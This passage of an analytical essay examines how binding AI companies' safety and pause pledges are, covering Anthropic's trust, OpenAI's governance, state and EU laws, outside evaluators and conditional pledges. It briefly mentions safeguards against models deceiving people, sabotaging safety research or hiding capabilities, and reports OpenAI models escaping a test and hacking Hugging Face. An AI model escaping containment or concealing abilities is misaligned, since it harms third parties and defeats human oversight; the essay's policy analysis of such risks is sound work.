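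The kind of people who serve on the trust has also changed. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That may suit a company that needs competent oversight, but it is unclear whether these trustees would use their authority to force a pause. Bernanke knows very well what it takes for an independent body to make an unpopular decision, but he presumably has less experience judging whether a model is dangerous.

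*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They act by choosing directors and giving advice. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, according to loops. Shortly before the public filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the trust could also block some major decisions, under terms the company had not disclosed.

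The board can change the safety policy after only consulting the trust. Directors the trust had chosen were already on the board when it approved removing the pause pledge, the company's best-known promise, in February 2026. They may have agreed with the change, for which there were decent arguments. Either way, the trust's growing share of the board did not prevent the pledge's removal.

A trust that disliked a future rewrite of the policy could replace its directors afterwards and have the new ones reverse it. But this would be slow, and if the company has trained and released the model in question by then, reversing the policy won't help much.

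### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 tested what a board with complete formal power can do. A nonprofit controlled the company. Its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. On November 17, four of the six did so, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and giving little further explanation.

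OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and Microsoft, its largest backer, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. The board appointed two interim chief executives in succession and within five days agreed to take Altman back, although no court had intervened and shareholders had no vote. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

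The board had not acted to enforce a particular safety promise. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Even if the board was wrong and the staff were right to resist, it seems unlikely that the same board could have imposed a long and expensive pause on the same staff.

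The directors lost because they had only legal control of the company. The employees could take most of its value to Microsoft within days. In terms of Lohmann's model of central banks, people could override the guardian without losing much, and they didn't need any formal right to do so. A better-prepared board, with a public explanation and a successor already in place, might have held out longer.

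This matters for Anthropic's decision to give employees a vote. Many of them joined because of the company's safety practices and might defend the trust against the founders. But OpenAI's staff had also joined a company with an idealistic charter, and Anthropic's employees own shares, work for the founders every day and could all find well-paid jobs elsewhere.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

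In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Outsiders with their own legal right to object thus got the company to keep a commitment it had planned to drop. Microsoft, by contrast, used its contractual right over OpenAI's AGI clause to get the clause weakened.

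OpenAI's restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, which gives it more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has. But most of the foundation's large fortune is in OpenAI shares, so a pause that halved their value would also leave it with much less money for its charitable work.

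OpenAI also made commitments to the two attorneys general. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

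The safety committee's power to halt a release is more specific than any power Anthropic's trust has. It is closer to delegation in the economic models, but it isn't a promise to halt. The committee has discretion with no binding numerical threshold, and its members can disagree about whether an AI model is too dangerous.

The weakest part of OpenAI's structure is the foundation board's independence from the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. By October 2026 it had met that minimum but not exceeded it. All members of the safety committee except its chair can also serve on both boards.

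The undertakings also depend on the two attorneys general, who can agree to looser terms. Both are elected, and their successors may have other priorities or fewer staff who understand AI. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) in June that the company might ask for changes if its governance made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation.

### What public benefit status lets outsiders enforce

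Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

Delaware law expressly provides that a company's public benefit clause creates no duty from directors to the people it is meant to benefit, even if that is all of humanity. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

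Anthropic's listing therefore made such a case far easier to bring. When the company raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, the 2 percent minimum was worth about $19 billion (Anthropic 2026). A group now needs only about 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price of $83 each. A few wealthy people who cared about AI safety could buy enough shares to sue.

Shareholders who sued would probably lose. A director meets the balancing duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Anthropic's board could argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, and a judge would be unlikely to call that irrational. The law doesn't rank the three interests, so a board can give safety a low weight as long as it can show that it considered safety. Companies must report to shareholders on the public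 benefit at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outside audit.

It is also not very hard for a company to drop its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. At Anthropic, the board would have to propose the change, so the directors chosen by the trust could block it as long as they held a majority of the board.

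The status is more useful for protecting directors who want to keep a promise. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's bid for Twitter was so high that the directors of an ordinary company could not refuse it, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. Similarly, shareholders would struggle to win damages from Anthropic's board for delaying a profitable model.

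The law permits a pause but does not require one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The listed public benefit corporations so far include companies that sell glasses, insurance and business software, and none has faced such a test.

### How much the guardians can protect

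The two companies' arrangements differ on most of the points that decided earlier cases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Its stake in the company's profits | None | About 26 percent of the shares at the restructuring |
| Formal power to halt a release | Only through directors | Yes, through the safety committee |
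| Overlap with the company's board | The trust is a separate body | Nine of the foundation's eleven directors |
| Who could weaken it | The founders and employees together | The attorneys general, by agreeing to new terms |

The best argument for such guardians is that they address the most visible ways promises fail when ownership changes. A buyer can't take over the whole board of either company by acquiring ordinary shares. Anthropic's trust holds its own share and can vote it without going to court, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had to sue and mostly found that they had no right to. Guardians can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policies, which a fixed rule can't do.

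Guardians may do good without ever using their powers. A chief executive who knows that four directors answer to a trust has a reason to raise safety problems early and to avoid proposals the trustees would strongly oppose. But outsiders can't observe this influence, and they would see much the same thing if the trustees were giving way to the chief executive.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because they could apparently override it on terms the company hadn't published. Anthropic has since disclosed much more, and the trust has gained the right to choose most of the board, so the title now looks too strong. But no trustee or trust-appointed director is publicly known to have forced the company to give up something it wanted, so the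 basic worry remains.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some way to remove guardians. Trustees who answer to nobody could become lazy, or wreck the company over a dispute largely unrelated to its mission. Investors might also refuse to finance a company they could never rescue. Fortune reported on an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could at the time end the trust. For a safety promise, though, the timing of removal matters more than whether removal is possible. Shareholders who can dismiss guardians during a pause will be most tempted to do so when the pause costs them most, and a long notice period would weaken that temptation.

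Guardians also depend on the company for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Trustees meet occasionally and have other jobs, and the people who know whether a model passed its tests work for the chief executive. Anthropic's trust can now ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports, and OpenAI's committee chair can sit in on board meetings. These powers help if someone inside the company is willing to show the guardians what they would otherwise miss.

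The hardest problem to fix is that these bodies protect such broad missions. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to serve the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's foundation is supposed to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Sincere trustees could disagree about whether this requires pausing or staying ahead of a reckless rival, so neither mission gives any assurance that a company will keep a promise to stop at a named danger level. To protect that promise, the company would have to write it into its charter and require the trustees' or foundation's consent to change it. Neither company has done this for a pause.

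## Laws that hold AI companies to their own promises

A charter protects a safety promise only if the company chooses to include it. Since 2025, California and New York have made it illegal for a large AI company to break its own published safety framework. The European Union also sets some standards for what a framework must achieve.

### How a framework becomes a duty

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The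 framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally.

SB 53 lets each company decide where to set its thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one. A company may promise to pause or only to hold a meeting, and the law holds it to whichever it wrote. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Staff who work on serious risks can report violations to the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. These reports could matter a good deal, because outsiders would rarely see a company break a rule about its internal work.

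New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same duty to comply and adds an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. AI companies pay the office's running costs, which should make it harder to defund than Hungary's fiscal council was. A company must also file a new disclosure statement whenever a model changes owners, so a buyer has to identify itself, though it doesn't have to keep the seller's framework.

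The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they do this. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reported that Meta declined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but can use other methods to do so.

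The safety part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls on companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not yet reached. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable. This commitment comes closer to a legally backed pause than anything in the American laws. Each company defines "acceptable" itself but has to justify its definition to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

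| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Its framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of a change | New text and reasons, in public, within 30 days | The same | New text and reasons, to the AI Office, within five business days |
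| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office for rules and disclosures | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Act sets the EU maximum. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission gained the power to impose it on August 2, 2026.

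### Weakening the framework before it binds

The two American laws penalize a company for breaching its framework, but neither has a clause that stops the company from weakening it, even the day before the old text would have required a pause. The company only has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may learn of the change after the model is out.

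A company that used those 30 days to hide a change would be taking a risk, because its report on the new model has to describe the steps it took to follow its framework, and both laws forbid materially misleading statements about compliance. It is also unclear whether the old text binds the company until the new one is published. A company that announces the change avoids all these problems.

Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It immediately published the new policy and its reasons for the change, which is all the law would have required. The law may not have required Anthropic to publish either, because the company had released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore leave its most ambitious promises out of the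 document that California can enforce.

These laws may encourage companies to promise less. If a company can be sued for breaking its framework, every ambitious sentence in it is a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would suggest deleting it or moving it elsewhere. Because the laws penalise companies for breaking a promise but not for rewriting it, they make rewriting relatively more attractive. There is no evidence that Anthropic rewrote its policy for this reason, and the company gave other reasons.

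SB 53 requires a company to explain changes to its framework, so it can't quietly drop a promise, as many companies did with their climate targets. But an explanation restrains a company only if somebody reacts to it, and even companies that openly missed their climate targets faced little reaction.

The EU code offers more protection against rewrites. After any update, the framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art", and the AI Office receives it unredacted. A company that dropped a pause would have to defend the weaker text to a regulator that can demand changes. However, the code defines state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what the developers of these models accept as best. If all the leading companies dropped the same safeguard, the standard could weaken too. This is plausible, since four of them had weakened or voided their pause pledges by June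 2026. The requirement that risks be acceptable is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on what competitors do.

Requiring companies to wait before a weaker framework takes effect would narrow the gap in the American laws. This waiting period would have the same limits as a notice period for taking a decision back from trustees. New York's office can consider extra reporting and publication requirements, but this power probably doesn't let it delay a company's amendments.

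### What a violation would cost

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. At that pace, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be roughly $2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

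California and New York both lowered their maximum penalties before their laws took effect. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before SB 53 passed, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even California's original maximum would have been less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue.

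In the terms of Lohmann's model of central banks, California's SB 53 sets the price of overriding a safety framework at a fine of about $1 million for breaching it and nothing for rewriting it. Neither would deter a company from overriding its framework to avoid a pause that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A prosecutor might multiply the fine by counting several violations, but the law doesn't explain how to count them.

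Besides the fine, a public finding that a company broke its safety rules could hurt it with customers and help shareholders who wanted to sue over what the company had told them. The evidence on fiscal rules also suggests that monitoring and independent enforcement matter more than formal sanctions. By that standard, the most damaging cut to SB 53 may have been the removal of outside audits from the enacted law. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, required outside auditors to check each year from 2030 whether companies were following their own protocols.

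The AI Office can also request documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer far more than the fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as meant to escalate, starting with requests for information. The Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice", so it will probably be slow to use the harsher measures. That may work well for clearing up misunderstandings, but less well when a company wants to release a dangerous model soon.

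### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out.

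The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. At the High level for cyberattacks, the framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

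OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

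Critics found this unconvincing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the documents were ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead explained its interpretation in the safety report that came out with the model.

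That timing is the most worrying part of the episode. A company that amends its framework has to publish a justification, but one that reinterprets it can say that nothing has changed. Reinterpreting a framework may therefore be easier than amending it, and it works best when the promises are loosely worded. If a judge had to decide what OpenAI's text required, the case could take years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

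In OpenAI's defense, it had no proof that the model reached the High level. It could have declared that the model fell short, and nobody could then have accused it of skipping that level's safeguards. A law that punishes companies for breaking their rules after a cautious declaration, but rarely catches those that never make one, gives companies a reason to be less cautious. Altman was in charge throughout, so the dispute wasn't about a new leader who disliked an inherited rule.

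The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

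California moved faster after an incident with a victim. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

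In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance, a centuries-old legal doctrine, doesn't depend on what a company promised. It is useful once something has gone wrong, whereas a pledge to pause is meant to prevent that.

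### Whether the laws will outlast their makers

A law binds a company regardless of who runs it, so a new chief executive or owner must follow the company's existing framework, but can also amend it. The law can lose its supporters, too. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and California elects its attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 percent of the US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. The figure overstates how much work the government gave up, because other bodies took over some of what the terminated agencies did. In later research, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer, but the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has since made it harder for Congress to insulate agencies this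 way.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Programmes faced a substantial risk of elimination at every age. They were more likely to shrink or end when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were created. This fits the earlier calculation about less committed successors.

The political conditions when a law passes also affect how stable it is. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long major federal laws passed since the 1950s went before Congress amended them. Laws passed under divided government, when no single party controlled both the presidency and Congress, were more likely to be amended later. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so the study measures how stable laws are, not whether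 they fail.

None of these studies measures enforcement, and officials can ignore a law that is still in force. The studies also cover federal politics, while SB 53 is a California law. Democrats have controlled California's legislature for decades, so the main danger in the Berry study, a legislature with different views, seems fairly unlikely there. SB 53 is at greater risk from a federal government run by Republicans.

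In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that the New York and California laws could both be targets. The order can't cancel a state law on its own. A court would have to rule the law invalid, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it.

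The order hasn't stopped the states so far. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treated SB 53 as a working law whose implementation would influence AI governance well beyond California. But SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. A single act of Congress could therefore remove the duty to follow a framework in several states, or replace it with a stronger national duty, as some current proposals would.

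The EU has already postponed part of its AI Act. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to meet most of their duties from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when the EU adopted the Act and when it approved the delay, although voters had elected a new European Parliament in between. The technical standards companies needed were late, so there was a practical case for the delay. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for the most advanced models still began on August 2, 2026.

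## Proposals for outside bodies, conditional pledges and forfeited money

California can punish an AI company for breaking its safety framework, but the company still writes the framework and decides when a model has crossed a threshold. During 2026 the heads of the leading companies proposed giving some of these decisions to outsiders. Their ideas range from an industry-funded testing body to a federal agency that could stop a training run. A company could also deposit money that it would lose if it broke its promise, though this option has had much less attention.

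### A standards body for the most capable models

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

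Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, as Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger body, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a government agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

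FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires nearly all who deal with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. An AI company that left a voluntary standards body could keep selling its models, so the body could embarrass the company but not stop the sales.

Thirty days before release is also too late to judge whether some pledges have been triggered. A pledge to pause training may take effect months before a company has anything to release, and a company can use a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it, so someone would have to monitor the training itself.

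### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors already work alongside bank staff in a similar arrangement. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

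*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

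The record so far suggests that companies rarely act in public on what outsiders tell them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about the most capable models, and the researchers judged that 179 of these pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific response from the company, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They also looked for effects on public policy from a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings. Policymakers had taken up 40 of these, and only one led to binding action.

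The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a warning. The researchers counted a response only if the company published it and credited the evaluation, so a company that quietly fixed the problem looks the same as one that did nothing. But outsiders deciding whether to believe a safety promise can't tell the two apart either.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes a duty to fix the faults that testers find and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. For a pause pledge, the most useful addition would be a rule that the evaluators' finding automatically stops the work until they withdraw the finding. Without such a rule, the chief executive would have better information but would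 still decide whether to pause.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge mainly because its competitors had made no equivalent commitment. A conditional pledge is meant to address this problem by binding a company only while its rivals are also bound.

In this example, two companies have models that have reached a dangerous ability, and each company can pause or continue. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much each company values the result, including its own safety.

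| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer pausing together to racing, but each would do best by continuing while the other pauses. Suppose A has promised to pause whatever B does. B then gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so it continues. B and everyone else can foresee that this would leave A with 0, and that A could get 1 by breaking its promise.

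Suppose A promises to pause only as long as B does too. If B continues, so does A, and both get 1. If B pauses, both get 3. B can no longer get 4 by letting A pause alone, so pausing is its best choice. A also risks very little, because if B refuses, A gets 1, the same as without a promise.

Under a conditional pledge, a new chief executive at either company who faces the same payoffs has the same reason to keep pausing, even if they don't feel bound by the pledge. This makes the design more resistant to turnover than most. It fails if the successor sees the payoffs differently. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary might value a joint pause at 0.5, and would then prefer the race.

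The argument also assumes that each company can tell whether the other has stopped. Take a six-month pause, with the payoffs spread evenly over it, and suppose A secretly continues. It gets 4 until B finds out and resumes, and 1 after that. If B finds out after four months, A averages

(4 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 3,

which is exactly what it would have had by being honest. So cheating pays unless B is likely to discover it within four months. If A keeps part of its lead afterwards and goes on getting 2, B has only three months. If B could never find out, A would always cheat, B would expect this, and neither would pause. Evaluators who can walk around both companies therefore matter more to a conditional pledge than to a unilateral one.

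### What the companies have said

When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June 2026, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said "Elon Musk would never slow down". Amodei published his essay on pacing on September 12. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed, and Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, had called the direction correct. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

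These statements are weaker than the conditional pledge in the example. None includes a condition that would oblige the speaker to stop, and only Amodei's specifies who would check. OpenAI's essay of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*, doesn't oblige the company to stop either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that it proposes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI did disclose that it had paused training its most capable models in September, which is better evidence of its willingness to pause than the essay.

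A company can also support a slowdown "if everyone agrees" because it expects somebody to refuse. The more rivals the condition covers, the more likely a refusal becomes, and Chinese companies are the obvious candidates to refuse. According to Parekh, Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. A condition that covered only American companies would be easier to meet, but the slowdown would have to end when that lead ran out.

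### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law. On September 18, six days after the chief executives' statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports their claim that the executives' public support amounted to an illegal agreement. The statements are weak commitments because they are vague, but that vagueness may help the companies in court, since it is hard to prove an agreement on terms that were never stated. A precise pledge with inspections would be more credible but easier to challenge in court.

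Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, noted that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on electricity costs instead. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

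Guidance would be quicker to obtain, but a new administration could withdraw it during a pause, and it wouldn't stop private customers from suing. A statutory exemption would protect the companies better on both counts. But the experts' caution is understandable, since companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing prices. A government-ordered slowdown would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule and would not need an agreement.

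### A government that can stop a training run

Amodei's November plan would have Congress create that power. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative procedure, to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and the agency could lengthen the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors.

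In September Amodei considered two ways for the law to set the pace of AI development. It could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or block models that passed an ability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh described this approach as close to a license to train and thought it the most far-reaching idea in the plan.

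Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to benefit itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that a large company can easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make small custom models can't. The plan as written covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most of those businesses would be exempt. But some safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and Sacks's argument would be much stronger if Congress extended the law to cover them.

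Other critics want regulation but distrust the companies that would write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A rule that holds everyone back by the same amount helps the leader stay in front, whatever the leader's motives are. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. These concerns are a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no thresholds at all.

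Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that the plan does too little. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research while it negotiates with China. The group's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. The company's six-week delay in pretraining, which looked like the larger sacrifice, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low, but they suggest that a pause pledge should specify which work stops. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is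 willing to pace the frontier*, considered even the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

Lifland still supports the blocking power. He expects bitter disputes about which models are too dangerous, but he trusts the companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own gains.

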